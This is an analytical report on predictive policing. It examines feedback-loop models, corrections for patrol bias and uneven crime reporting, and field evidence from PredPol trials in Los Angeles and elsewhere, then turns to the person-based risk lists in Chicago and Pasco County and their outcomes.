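### Adding reports from residents

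Most forecasting systems also use reported incidents, which arrive from both areas every day. Ensign and colleagues give discovered incidents a weight w_d and reported ones a weight w_r, which add up to 1. If d_A and r_A are the rates of discovery and reporting in A, and x is A's share of patrols, the average day adds this much to the urn:

- for A: w_d d_A x + w_r r_A
- for B: w_d d_B (1 − x) + w_r r_B

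The split stops changing when A's share of the new balls equals its existing share, x. Solving for x gives the long-run share of patrols:

x\* = [Δ + R − √((Δ + R)² − 4Δ w_r r_A)] / 2Δ

Here Δ = w_d(d_B − d_A) is the weighted difference in discoveries, and R = w_r(r_A + r_B) is the total weight of reports.

For Oakland, the estimated rates are 2.82 incidents per day in the quieter area (A) and 3.69 in the busier one (B). With equal weights, Δ is 0.435, R is 3.255 and w_r r_A is 1.41, so x\* is 40.1%. The busier area therefore settles at 59.9% of patrols, about three percentage points above its 56.7% share of the crime. Reports stop the runaway but leave this error in place permanently.

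Equal weights probably exaggerate the loop for crimes like burglary. With them, discoveries account for about a third of new records in this model, well above the 6% estimate for police on the scene. Lowering w_d to about 0.11 reduces discoveries to 6%. The table shows the busier area's long-run share under each assumption, including a comparison with a randomly chosen area that had an estimated 2.36 incidents per day.

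| Incidents per day | Correct share | Discoveries only | Equal weights | Discoveries 6% of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.69 and 2.82 | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% | 57.1% |
| 3.69 and 2.36 | 61.0% | 100% | 65.9% | 61.6% |

The formula therefore gives some support to both sides of the argument about Oakland. A system that relies on discoveries runs away completely, while one that relies almost entirely on accurate reports is off by less than a percentage point. The error also grows as the areas differ more, which is when a forecast would be most useful.

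Ensign and colleagues also ran PredPol's formula on pairs of Oakland areas, with 300 simulated runs of a year each. The share of patrols varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct level. Adding reported incidents did not fix this.

### Correcting for where the police went

The urn model goes wrong because it gives every discovery the same weight, wherever it happens. Ensign and colleagues propose drawing a second ball after each discovery and adding the new record only if the two balls have different colours. The chance of adding a record for A is then x λ_A (1 − x), and for B it is (1 − x) λ_B x. The factor x(1 − x) appears in both expressions and cancels, so new records arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates, λ_A to λ_B.

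In practice, this means discarding a share of each area's recorded crimes in proportion to how often police visit it. Suppose officers spend 90 days in A and 10 in B, and discover one crime on 10% of their days in each area. They will record nine crimes in A and one in B. Keeping 10% of A's records and 90% of B's leaves an average of 0.9 for each area, which shows that their rates are equal.

An agency can weight each discovery instead of throwing data away. Dividing A's nine crimes by 0.9 and B's one crime by 0.1 gives ten for each. Survey researchers use the same method, which Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952, when they interview some groups more often than others, so a person with a one-in-ten chance of being interviewed counts as ten people.

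The correction applies only to discoveries. Reports do not depend on patrols in this model, so down-weighting them would introduce a new error. Because the method changes only a forecast's input data, a police force could use it with commercial software whose workings it can't see. When Ensign and colleagues applied it to PredPol's formula, the patrol shares still fluctuated, but around the correct level.

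Some noise is unavoidable, because the estimate for a rarely visited area depends on a few heavily weighted records. If officers never visit an area, no weight can make up for the missing discoveries. The urn avoids this by choosing patrols at random, so each area has some chance of a visit. PredPol sends officers to the top 20 boxes, so the box ranked 21st gets no patrol from the forecast. A force that wanted to use the correction would have to send officers to some lower-ranked boxes at random and record how often they went.

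### When residents' reports are uneven

Both the urn and its repair assume that residents report crime at its true rate, or at least at the same rate everywhere. Ensign and colleagues say their solutions might fail without this assumption. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) tested the effect of uneven reporting alone, using a simulation without discovered incidents or patrol feedback.

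The researchers based their simulation on a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia. The share of victims who said they had told the police ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 districts. The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes to match each district's population and victimization rate, then deleted those that victims would not have reported. They fitted a model similar to PredPol's and used it to pick the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest predicted crime each day. Because they had generated the crimes with the same kind of formula, any large error had to come from the missing reports.

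A model trained on all the crimes picked about the right number of hot spots in each district. The model trained only on reported crimes picked 20.4% of the true number in Usaquén, where 13% of victims reported, and 126.1% in Kennedy, where 28% did. A square in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to be chosen.

Reports are therefore a less reliable guide to true crime rates than the urn model suggests. If two areas had equal crime but the reporting rates of Kennedy and Usaquén, allocating patrols by reports alone would send 68% to the first and 32% to the second. Correcting the data on crimes discovered by patrols would not help, because the error is in the reports.

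Akpinar and colleagues divided each district's forecast by its reporting rate. This brought the number of predicted hot spots in each district closer to the true number, but the hot spots were often in the wrong squares, because a single rate for a district can't show where within it the unreported crimes happened. Few police forces know the reporting rate even by district. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) looks for places where reporting is unusual compared with similar places, but warns that identifying such a place does not provide an estimate of its unreported crime.

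Policing can also change how much crime residents report. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (2025) cites research showing that people are more willing to report crime if they see the police as just and legitimate. Isaac describes a study in which a 10% larger police force was associated with a 1.5% higher rate of reporting for household thefts. In another study he describes, minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat a man named Frank Jude. Patrols could therefore distort the counts of both reported and discovered incidents, upward or downward.

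### If patrols prevent crime

None of these models includes deterrence, although patrols are sent to prevent crime. To add it to the urn model, suppose a patrol prevents a fraction c of the day's crime in the area it visits, and that discoveries and reports both fall by that fraction. An area with crime rate λ then adds (1 − c)λ to the records on a day with a patrol and w_r λ on a day without one. The two amounts are equal when c = w_d.

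If patrols prevent less crime than this, visited areas still produce extra records and the loop continues in a weaker form. If they prevent more, visited areas produce fewer records than unvisited ones. The forecast is then self-negating, and the police gradually move away from places that would be dangerous without them.

When discoveries make up 6% of the records, w_d is about 0.11, so patrols would cancel the loop by preventing 11% of crime. With equal weights they would have to prevent 50%, and with discoveries alone, all of it. For burglary, then, even the direction of the feedback depends on how well patrols prevent crime, and field studies of this have had mixed results, according to Akpinar and colleagues.

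### A simulation of a whole city

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) covers all of Baltimore's residential neighbourhoods instead of two areas. It compares PredPol's formula with two versions of an older method, a hot-spot map that shows where recorded crime is densest. One version uses the past month of records and the other at least a year.

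The researchers placed officers for each of 300 days starting on January 1, 2019, using the city's real crime records. One officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime, two had a 75% chance and three had an 87.5% chance. The next day's forecast used only detected crimes, plus reported ones in half of the settings. The eight settings covered every combination of 40 or 400 officers, with or without reports, and all crimes or only aggravated assaults.

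PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest average gap in police presence between Black and White neighbourhoods in five. But feedback seemed to affect it more often, as police became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods in all eight settings with PredPol, six with the one-month map and three with the longer one. Going back to simple hot-spot maps would therefore not remove the loop, though using data from a longer period seems to slow it down.

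Whether police shifted towards Black or White neighbourhoods depended on the crime data. With aggravated assaults, PredPol shifted police towards Black neighbourhoods over time. With all crimes, it shifted them towards White neighbourhoods in most settings, although Black neighbourhoods still had more police on average in most of the simulations. Semsar and colleagues contrast this with Lum and Isaac's finding from Oakland, but that study compared police records with a health survey, whereas the Baltimore simulation treats police records as a complete list of crimes. If Baltimore's police had over-recorded crime in Black neighbourhoods before 2019, the simulation would count the excess as real.

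The study also assumes that patrols deter nobody and that every neighbourhood reports 40% of its crimes, which excludes the problem that Akpinar and colleagues found in Bogotá. All eight settings include the feedback, and the locations of real crime in Baltimore shifted during those 300 days, so some of the drift may reflect that shift instead of the effect of patrols on the data.

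## What happened when police used crime forecasts

No published study appears to have followed a working crime forecast for long enough, with good records of where officers went, to show whether crimes recorded on the patrols it prompted were shaping its later predictions. Researchers have instead tested parts of this feedback loop, asking whether patrols in forecast areas reduce crime, whom officers arrest there, and whether a force's records change after it adopts the software. Nearly all of this evidence concerns PredPol.

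### Random maps in Los Angeles

Between November 2011 and January 2013, Mohler and colleagues tested PredPol's formula in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department: Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest. Each day, a crime analyst and the algorithm separately chose 20 boxes on a map for each 12-hour shift. After both had chosen, a random draw decided whose map officers would use for the next 24 hours. The maps looked identical except for where the boxes were, and neither officers nor their commanders knew that there were two kinds of map. Officers logged their visits to the boxes on the computers in their cars. After dropping the days when the analyst was away, the researchers had 249 days with the algorithm's map and 261 with the analyst's.

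The researchers compared accuracy using maps that officers had not been given. In Kent, officers received neither map during the test. In Southwest, the researchers judged each map only on days when officers had the other one. The algorithm's boxes contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analyst's. Using maps that officers did not have was a sensible precaution, because a patrol that prevents a burglary makes a correct forecast look wrong. The precaution was incomplete, because about 9% of the boxes in Southwest appeared on both maps.

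The effect on crime is less certain. The researchers estimated that patrols using the algorithm's map reduced crime by 7.4% at the average amount of patrol time. The estimated reduction for the analyst's map was 3.5%, which was not statistically significant. The US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions website describes the algorithm's patrols as significantly better than the analyst's. But Brantingham and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the trial, later wrote that the estimates were too imprecise to show this.

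Officers' maps were also assigned at random, but the time they spent in the boxes was not. Officers have more spare time on quiet days, so days with more patrolling could have less crime even if the patrols prevented none. Isaac cites a randomized trial of a forecasting system in Shreveport, Louisiana, that found no significant change in property crime.

The Los Angeles trial was a poor test for a feedback loop because it switched between the algorithm's map and the analysts' map from day to day. Every morning the algorithm used the past year's records, which included crimes recorded under both maps, and the analysts had access to the department's records too. Anything that Monday's patrols added to the records could affect both of Tuesday's maps, so comparing the maps would not reveal the effect. To see a loop build up, researchers would need to give some areas the forecast for months and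 compare them with areas that never had it.

### Arrests in the forecast boxes

Brantingham and colleagues used the same trial to find out whether the algorithm's map changed whom police arrested. Two of the three researchers, Brantingham and Mohler, had a financial interest in the answer because they were co-founders and directors of PredPol, as the team disclosed in the published version.

In each cell of the table, the first figure is for days with the analyst's map and the second for days with the algorithm's. The researchers scaled up the algorithm's figures for North Hollywood because its map was used on fewer days there.

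| Division | Arrests in the whole division | Arrests in the boxes | Arrests per 100 recorded crimes in the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 1,016 / 1,092 | 33 / 61 | 14.9 / 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 1,614 / 1,531 | 34 / 57 | 7.0 / 5.6 |
| Southwest | 2,840 / 2,702 | 102 / 208 | 10.3 / 10.7 |

Arrests in the boxes roughly doubled when the algorithm chose them, while arrests across each division changed little. The researchers attribute the increase to the algorithm picking places with more crime. This is plausible because its boxes had about 2.2 times as many recorded crimes as the analyst's, close to the difference in the accuracy tests. If the algorithm's map had instead led officers to discover many more offences, arrests per recorded crime should have risen, since an officer who finds drugs usually records a crime and makes an arrest. That rate did not rise noticeably in any division.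 But officers also patrolled the analyst's boxes, so this is weak evidence about how much crime patrols discover compared with no patrols.

The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two maps, either in the boxes or across the divisions, but few arrests were made in the boxes. In Southwest, Black people made up 70% of arrests in the analyst's boxes and 76% in the algorithm's. Based on the published counts, the 95% interval for that difference runs from 4 points lower in the algorithm's boxes to 17 points higher. Brantingham and colleagues' conclusion that "predictive policing did not result in biased arrests" is stronger than these figures support.

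Even a precise finding of no difference would not rule out a bias that both maps shared. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal crime, but police have recorded twice as much in one of them. If an analyst and an algorithm both rely on those records, each will put two-thirds of the boxes in the neighbourhood with more recorded crime. Arrests will have the same racial mix under either map, so the trial will show no difference. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't show whether arrests in Los Angeles were already biased.

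According to The Markup, a 2018 study led by one of PredPol's founders estimated that if Indianapolis police had used the system, Latino residents would have had two to four times as much patrolling as White residents.

### Looking for changes in the Los Angeles records

Isaac's thesis examines the same three divisions. In one chapter, Isaac investigates whether PredPol's arrival led officers to manipulate crime reports. Manipulation was plausible because pressure to show falling crime had distorted police records before. Isaac cites Los Angeles Times reporting that the department had downgraded more than 14,000 violent crimes since 2005.

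The chapter examines the last digits of crime counts. In honest records of large numbers, each digit from 0 to 9 should come last about 10% of the time, but people who invent numbers tend to favour some digits. During the trial, the departure from an even spread grew by about a tenth in all three divisions, though none of the increases was statistically significant. In North Hollywood it kept growing after the trial. Isaac describes this trend as significant at the 5% level, but the thesis's results table shows significance only at the 10% level.

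The test is also a poor fit for such small numbers. Los Angeles records about 180,000 crimes a year across 1,135 reporting districts, or about 13 per district per month. Property crime counts would be even lower, so low digits would be common even if nobody had changed anything.

In another chapter, Isaac objected that racial groups differ in size, so he converted arrests in the boxes into rates per 100,000 residents and found a significant increase for Black residents. But each group's population was the same on both kinds of day, so dividing by it can't change how the days compare. In Foothill, arrests of Black people rose from two to nine, a 4.5-fold increase in both counts and rates.

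The significant result seems to come from treating rates as counts. In a group of 5,000 people, two and nine arrests are rates of 40 and 180 per 100,000. Testing these rates as if they were 40 and 180 arrests greatly overstates the evidence.

Isaac also compared arrest rates before and after PredPol's introduction, which comes closer to testing for a feedback loop. In the areas that had the most recorded crime beforehand, the monthly arrest rate for Black residents rose by 47.5% in Foothill, 38% in Southwest and 55.5% in North Hollywood, but the rate for White residents of the same Foothill areas rose by 48.4%. Isaac did not compare these divisions with others that had no forecasts, so a citywide change in policing could explain the increases. The thesis also gives identical monthly averages for Foothill and North Hollywood despite their different percentage increases, so at least one set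 of figures must be wrong.

According to the thesis, loitering, drug possession and other "quality of life" offences accounted for 35% to 41% of arrests in the three divisions during the trial. Officers sent to a box by a burglary forecast may therefore arrest people there for other offences. In Los Angeles, the forecast did not use those arrests, because it used only data on burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles.

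### Boxes that officers stopped receiving

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023), a draft paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, estimates what happens in a place when PredPol puts it on the patrol map. The study covers an unnamed US jurisdiction of more than a million people, where officers received 24 patrol boxes per district each shift.

Until November 20, 2019, the daytime forecasts used records of assault, robbery, car theft and theft from vehicles, along with calls reporting gunshots. The police then added burglaries of homes and businesses, which changed the boxes that officers received. PredPol kept generating the old boxes in the background. Jabri could therefore compare old-style boxes that officers had received before the change with similar ones that they did not receive after it:

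Y = βA + δO + ξN + controls + error

Y is the number of incidents in a box during a shift. O is 1 if the old forecast picked the box, A is 1 if officers also received that forecast, and N is 1 if the box was on the new map that replaced the old forecast. β is the effect of sending officers the old forecast. The controls account for each box's usual level of crime, its recent crime and district-wide changes. The table gives results per 1,000 boxes per shift, with 95% intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

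| Outcome | Average in forecast boxes | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crime | 9.3 | −2.9 | −5.8 to just below 0 |
| Same, including the eight surrounding boxes | 25.3 | −4.8 | −9.2 to −0.4 |
| Calls reporting gunshots | 0.5 | +0.6 | +0.1 to +1.1 |
| Traffic incidents | 1.7 | +0.8 | −0.1 to +1.6 |

Serious crime fell by about 30%, with no sign that it had moved to the surrounding boxes. Gunshot calls rose, perhaps because officers heard shots themselves or because residents were more willing to call when police were nearby. Traffic incidents probably rose too, possibly because officers were stopping more cars.

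These results are the best field evidence that the direction of feedback depends on the type of crime. Gunshot calls were an input to the forecast, so the extra calls would have helped keep officers in the same boxes, while the fall in thefts and violence would have moved officers elsewhere. That fall was about five times as large as the rise in calls, so this forecast was probably self-negating overall.

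The size of the effect is uncertain. The police had no records of where officers went, so Jabri had to assume that they patrolled the boxes more. The old boxes that officers no longer received also ranked lower once burglary counted, so they may have differed from the earlier boxes in ways the controls miss. A regression discontinuity at the cut-off for becoming a box gave a much larger fall of 64% in serious crime. But Jabri couldn't see PredPol's scores and had to reconstruct them with a neural network, then discard the roughly 8% of cases it misclassified.

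Jabri also found signs of a racial gap that the Los Angeles trial could not have detected, because it had no days without directed patrols. Arrests for serious violent crime fell by 0.34 per 1,000 boxes among White people, from an expected 0.41, but by only 0.08 among Black people, from an expected 0.99. The difference between these proportional changes was not quite significant in the boxes themselves (p = 0.085), but it was significant when Jabri included the surrounding boxes (p = 0.019).

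For traffic incidents, arrests of Black people appeared to rise, and the gap with White people was barely significant (p = 0.047). There was no sign of a gap for serious property crime. There were few arrests and several comparisons, so these results only suggest that patrols in forecast boxes affect Black and White people differently.

### Millions of forecasts but few patrol records

The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) was the first independent analysis of real PredPol forecasts across the country. It covered 5.9 million forecasts for 38 police and sheriff's departments between February 2018 and January 2021. The news site Gizmodo had found the forecasts on an unsecured server.

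In at least 84% of the jurisdictions, the neighbourhoods with the most forecasts had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the jurisdiction as a whole. Poorer neighbourhoods also tended to get more forecasts. The overall correlations were modest, with the number of forecasts having a median correlation of 0.16 with the Black share of residents and −0.26 with the White share. The company's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, replied that residents reported more crime in the areas with more forecasts.

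The forecasts alone can't show whether he was right. They would look the same whether these areas had more crime, residents reported more of it, or past patrols had inflated the records. A feedback loop would make forecasts grow more concentrated in the places that officers visited than in similar places that they skipped. To test for this, The Markup would have needed patrol records, which nearly every department refused to provide.

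The few available records suggest that officers often ignored the forecasts. In Plainfield, New Jersey, the logs showed officers responding to fewer than 2% of them, though the logs may have been incomplete. An inspector general in Los Angeles found that officers spent less than a minute at most forecast locations. If officers rarely visit these locations, any feedback loop between forecasts and policing will be weak. Infrequent visits would also explain why, in the 11 departments that supplied arrest data, arrest rates in forecast areas were the same on days with and without a forecast.

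Some departments did use PredPol to forecast drug crime, the use most likely to create a feedback loop. Piscataway, New Jersey, received nearly 9,600 forecasts of drug-related offences, although MacDonald said the company told clients not to include such offences. This weakens one objection to the Oakland simulation, which is that PredPol does not forecast drug crime. It doesn't show that a loop developed in Piscataway, which would also depend on where officers went and what they recorded.

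### How prevention and detection can cancel out

Patrols can reduce crime and increase the share of it that police record. Total recorded crime reflects both effects, so it may not change even when both are large. Suppose victims report half of all burglaries, while police learn of drug offences only by discovering them. Suppose also that patrols prevent a quarter of burglaries and a fifth of drug offences, but raise the share of drug offences that police discover from one in 20 to one in eight. Recorded burglaries would fall by a quarter and recorded drug offences would double, leaving the total unchanged if police had previously recorded four burglaries for every drug offence.

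| | Without patrols | With patrols |
|---|---|---|
| Burglaries | 40 | 30 |
| Burglaries that victims report | 20 | 15 |
| Drug offences | 100 | 80 |
| Drug offences that police discover | 5 | 10 |
| **All offences** | **140** | **110** |
| **All recorded offences** | **25** | **25** |

A police force that looked only at the total would conclude that the patrols had done nothing, although they had prevented 30 offences. A forecast trained on the total would not change. If the forecast were trained on burglaries instead, police would send fewer patrols to the area, even if burglary would return to its old level without them. If it were trained on drug offences, they would send more, because recorded offences had doubled even though real ones had fallen.

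Separating reported from discovered incidents would reveal much of this, though not any change in how readily residents report crime.

### Who still uses crime forecasts

Almost 60 US cities used PredPol in 2015, according to Jabri. By 2021 many departments had stopped using it, including 11 of the 13 that answered The Markup's questions. A few criticized it. Piscataway's police chief, Thomas Mosier, called it "a useless tool". The police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, saw no need to pay for a system "to tell us what we already knew", for example that a shopping plaza had a shoplifting problem. Only the department in Elgin, Illinois, expressed concern about the racial and economic disparities that The Markup had found.

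Officers elsewhere had similar complaints. Isaac describes a 2016 survey in Burbank, California, in which 75% of officers said morale was low or extremely low, with PredPol among the main reasons. The forecasts sent them to obvious places such as shopping centres, and sometimes to a police station where there had been a surge in reports, but Burbank's police chief kept the system.

Los Angeles, where the trials took place, stopped using PredPol in 2020. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, and SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, effectively bought it in 2023. SoundThinking had already acquired HunchLab, another forecasting firm. Forecasting may therefore survive as a feature of larger police software packages. A speaker at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025) suggested that such AI-driven forecasts could become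 integral to this software.

R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* recommends another method, risk terrain modelling, which links crime to features of a place such as bars or vacant buildings. The report cites reductions in crime in Newark and Kansas City. Risk terrain modelling is easier to inspect than PredPol, but it still relies on recorded crime.

Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of the police forces using place-based forecasts in 2026. Semsar and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that Baltimore's police began using such tools around 2018 without any prior independent evaluation.

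## Police lists of people expected to offend: Chicago and Pasco County

Some police forces have tried to forecast who will be involved in crime, as well as where it will happen. Forecasts about people can affect later forecasts more directly. An officer sent to an area may record an offence by anyone there, but an officer sent to a named person's home mostly adds to the records of that person and their family. If the next score counts those records, one visit can make another more likely. Chicago and Pasco County, Florida, both used forecasts about people to make lists, and both have ended them.

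### What Chicago's list predicted

The Chicago Police Department began scoring people in 2012. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) describes six versions of the model, all built by a team at the Illinois Institute of Technology. The first five produced the Strategic Subject List, often called the "heat list".

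The first version estimated a person's chance of becoming a homicide victim from the number of homicide victims police had arrested with that person and the number they had arrested with one of that person's co-arrestees. Friends whom police had never arrested together had no link in the data, so the score depended on police activity from the start.

Later versions estimated the chance that a person would be involved in a shooting, as victim or offender, in the next 18 months. The fifth version used these inputs:

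- shootings, serious assaults and batteries in which the person was the victim
- arrests for violence, weapons and drugs
- age at the latest arrest, with younger people scoring higher
- the trend in the person's involvement in crime
- gang affiliation

The sixth version dropped drug arrests and gang affiliation. According to a 2017 news analysis reposted by the AI Incident Database, having been shot or assaulted predicted future gun violence far better than a weapons arrest did. Police could raise someone's score by arresting them but had much less control over the most informative inputs.

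The department scored everyone it had arrested in the previous four years, which came to 399,412 people by July 2018. People whom police had never arrested got no score, even if they had been shot. The department said it would pay closer attention to people who scored 250 or more, according to the advocacy group Upturn (2017).

### What officers did with the scores

In March 2013 the department sent its district commanders a list of 426 people. It had planned to give each of the 22 districts its 20 highest scorers, plus anyone with the maximum score, but headquarters staff changed the selection using their own intelligence information.

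Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated this first list. They found that commanders had received almost no guidance on how to use it. Most told their officers to visit listed people at home or to make contact if they saw them in the street. The researchers also watched 48 presentations at management meetings, and in two-thirds of them nobody mentioned the list. The advice that senior officers did give included finding ways to detain listed people for longer.

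The department later used the scores to help choose people for "custom notifications", visits in which officers warned people about their risk and offered social services. Under its rules, someone who had received a notification could face harsher charges if arrested later. District commanders could also use the score as one of ten criteria for picking repeat offenders for tougher prosecution. From March 2015, officers wrote scores into arrest reports, where outside agencies could see them.

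### The evaluation of the first list

The department would not choose people for the list at random, so Saunders and colleagues built a comparison group. They started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim but were not on the list. This group included some people with high scores because of the changes at headquarters and because some districts had more high scorers than others. The researchers gave each person a weight of p/(1 − p), where p was the estimated chance that the department would list someone with that record. The weighting made the group resemble the listed people but reduced its effective size to 273. The listed people still had higher average scores (269 against 209), and the researchers adjusted for this separately.

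The table compares the two groups over the following year, with 95% intervals calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Outcome | Ratio, listed to comparison | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Shooting victim | 0.80 | 0.37 to 1.75 |
| Murder victim | 1.04 | 0.28 to 3.85 |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.24 to 6.70 |
| Arrest for murder | 1.57 | 0.64 to 3.89 |
| Any arrest | 1.22 | 0.91 to 1.61 |
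| Any contact card (an officer's record of a stop or conversation) | 1.48 | 1.11 to 1.98 |

Saunders and colleagues concluded that the list had not changed anyone's chance of becoming a victim, but their confidence intervals are too wide to establish this. The list could have more than halved the risk of being shot or raised it by three-quarters. Homicides across the city fell after the list came out, but the researchers found similar falls when they tested false starting dates from October 2012 onwards, so the decline had begun earlier. Only three of the 405 people murdered in the following year were on the list.

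The result for shooting arrests is based on only nine listed people and five in the weighted comparison group. Even if the groups were the same size, those counts would give a ratio of only 1.8, so much of the reported difference comes from the statistical adjustment.

### Why more listed people were arrested for shootings

Listed people may have committed more shootings because of how police treated them. Saunders and colleagues thought this unlikely because they had seen no sign of such a surge in the press or in their interviews with commanders, who were generally frank about the pilot's problems. The arrest records help little, since they give the date of the shooting for only five of the nine people, and one of those shootings happened before the list existed.

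Officers recorded more contact with listed people, and this closer watching could also have led to more arrests. But the researchers estimated that the extra contact explained only about 1% of the effect on shooting arrests. This makes closer watching a less likely explanation, though it doesn't rule out surveillance that officers didn't record.

The department suggested that officers had used the list to look for suspects after shootings. Saunders and colleagues favour this explanation, which fits an increase in arrests for shootings without a clear increase in arrests overall. If it is right, the list may have helped police solve real crimes.

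Headquarters may also have chosen people whom police already suspected of violence, and the weighting could not correct for intelligence missing from the data. This explanation is hard to separate from the department's own, and with so few arrests, the result may also be partly due to chance.

If police used the list to find suspects, they would solve a larger share of the shootings that listed people committed, which would make the score look more accurate than it was. Mathbabe's 2016 blog post *Chicago's "Heat List" predicts arrests, doesn't protect people or deter crime* repeats an earlier complaint that police arrested people on the list and then cited those arrests as proof of its accuracy. The developers later reported that 29% of the 400 highest scorers became involved in gun violence within 18 months. That figure may have the same problem if "involved" includes being arrested for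 a shooting.

### The audit and the end of the list

The Chicago Police Department and the developers presented the score as a neutral way to direct limited resources. Upturn's *What is the system trying to predict?* reports that Miles Wernick, who led the research, called the approach "unbiased" and "quantitative" and compared it to identifying smoking as a risk factor for lung cancer. The model did not use race, gender or location. On its website, the department said that custom notifications considered a person's specific recent involvement in crime, not personal attributes or the crime rate where they lived. Filter's *The Lessons of Chicago's Disastrous "Crime Prediction" Experiment* quotes Eddie Johnson, then the police superintendent, as saying in 2016 that 1,400 people were driving the city's gun violence.

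That number is hard to reconcile with a system that scored almost 400,000 people. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that the scores were unreliable and that the department had neither trained officers properly nor controlled who could see the results. One district commander believed that about 95% of the people scored were gang members or associates, but the department's own data identified 16% as members. The model also counted arrests that had ended in acquittal or without charge, so the Inspector General warned that people could face consequences for crimes they had not been convicted of.

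The department told the Inspector General in August 2019 that it would end the programme, and did so on November 1. The $3.8 million in federal grants that funded the models had run out a month earlier. In January 2019 the department had no plan for continuing without the grant and the university, and in August it still did not have the algorithm. Lack of money and poor planning probably contributed to the programme's end at least as much as any doubts about the scores.

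### How Pasco County chose its targets

Chris Nocco became sheriff of Pasco County in 2011 and promised to stop crime before it happened. The Tampa Bay Times' September 2020 investigation, *Targeted*, describes an algorithm that gave people points for their criminal records. They got points for being a suspect and for each arrest, even if prosecutors dropped the charges. Their scores rose further if they missed a court date, violated probation or appeared in at least five police reports, even as a witness or victim.

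Every three months, the system produced a pool of candidates. CAIR Florida's *Petition for Writ of Mandamus* (2022), part of the civil-rights group's public-records lawsuit, reports that the pool held about 1,800 people and that the score covered a three-year history. Analysts chose 100 "prolific offenders" from the pool by hand, and those people stayed in the programme for at least two years. Analysts and commanders also picked other targets, such as "Top 5" offenders in each district. The sheriff's office gave the newspaper the names of 946 people the office had targeted since 2015, at least one in ten of whom had been under 18.

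The office kept a separate list of schoolchildren. Bedi and McGrory (2020), in *Pasco's sheriff uses grades and abuse histories to label schoolchildren potential criminals*, found that it combined three sources:

- the school district's early-warning data on grades, attendance and behaviour, much like the data behind Wisconsin's dropout score
- state child-welfare records, including histories of abuse
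- the office's own records, including curfew violations, running away, and drugs or alcohol

The system rated each child in 16 categories, from "on track" to "critical". One D grade, three absences in a quarter, or witnessing violence at home was enough for an "at risk" rating. The office said 420 pupils were on the list. It did not tell them or their parents, and the school superintendent said he had not known about this use of the data.

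The sheriff's office said it used the list only to offer mentoring and resources, such as fishing trips and clothes. It also said the list was meant to find children at risk of becoming victims or harming themselves. But its manual did not mention those risks, and in five places it described the children as potential offenders. The manual encouraged officers in schools to look for "the seeds of criminal activity" and collect information for investigations.

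### From a score to an arrest

*Defendant Sheriff Nocco's Second Amended Motion for Summary Judgment on All Claims* (2023), a court filing by the Pasco County sheriff, says the rules required at least one check a month on each prolific offender but did not dictate how deputies should behave. The Tampa Bay Times counted more than 12,500 checks between September 2015 and its investigation in 2020. Deputies visited one 15-year-old, Rio Wojtecki, at least 21 times in about four months, although he already had a probation officer.

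Royce Rodgers, a former corporal, told the newspaper that when people would not cooperate, his team looked for violations of local property rules, such as long grass or faded mailbox numbers, and issued citations. Some people didn't pay the fine, which could lead to a warrant and then an arrest. Rodgers was suing the sheriff's office, which blamed him for any breach of its procedures, but other evidence supports parts of his account. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers in a later case, quotes a deputy who wrote in an email that "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison".

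Relatives bore many of the consequences. Rio's mother received two citations and paid $100 in fines. Deputies once saw a 17-year-old smoking inside the home of Robert Jones, whose son was a target. When Jones would not make the teenagers come out, the deputies arrested him. Prosecutors dropped the charges, but nine days later deputies arrested him again for missing a hearing about a citation he said he had never received.

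Tammy Heilman's son was also a target. In 2016 she drove away from a deputy who was asking about her son's dirt bike, and the deputy stopped and arrested her. The deputy told her that the sheriff's office had instructed deputies to enforce "every single violation" against households whose members were committing crimes. The office said the deputy stopped her because a child was not wearing a seat belt, which Heilman disputes. She pleaded guilty to charges from this arrest and from another in 2018.

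In a case brought by Jones, Heilman and two others, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2024) shows that deputies often came because someone had called about a crime, sometimes one within a plaintiff's own family. The judge found that the plaintiffs bore some responsibility for every citation and that no citation or arrest "was plainly unjustified", but found enough evidence of interference with family life to leave that question for trial.

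### The sheriff's defence and the settlement

The sheriff's office credited the programme with a 35.6% fall in property crime between 2011 and 2019, including a 74.4% fall in residential burglaries. In the Tampa Bay Times' *Read the Pasco Sheriff's Office response to our investigation*, the office also says the system avoids bias because it is "blind to anything but the criminal history of an individual". That claim is hard to reconcile with a score that rose when someone was repeatedly a victim or witness.

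Property crime fell at similar rates in the areas covered by the seven largest neighbouring forces. The sheriff's office replied that many of those forces also used intelligence-led policing. But only one told the newspaper that it identified prolific offenders and sometimes checked on them, and four others said they did not use algorithms to choose people. Violent crime per resident rose by 8% in the sheriff's jurisdiction and fell in the others, according to the newspaper's analysis. The office put the rise at 4% for the whole county and attributed part of the increase to better reporting of rape. These comparisons cannot isolate the programme's effect on crime.

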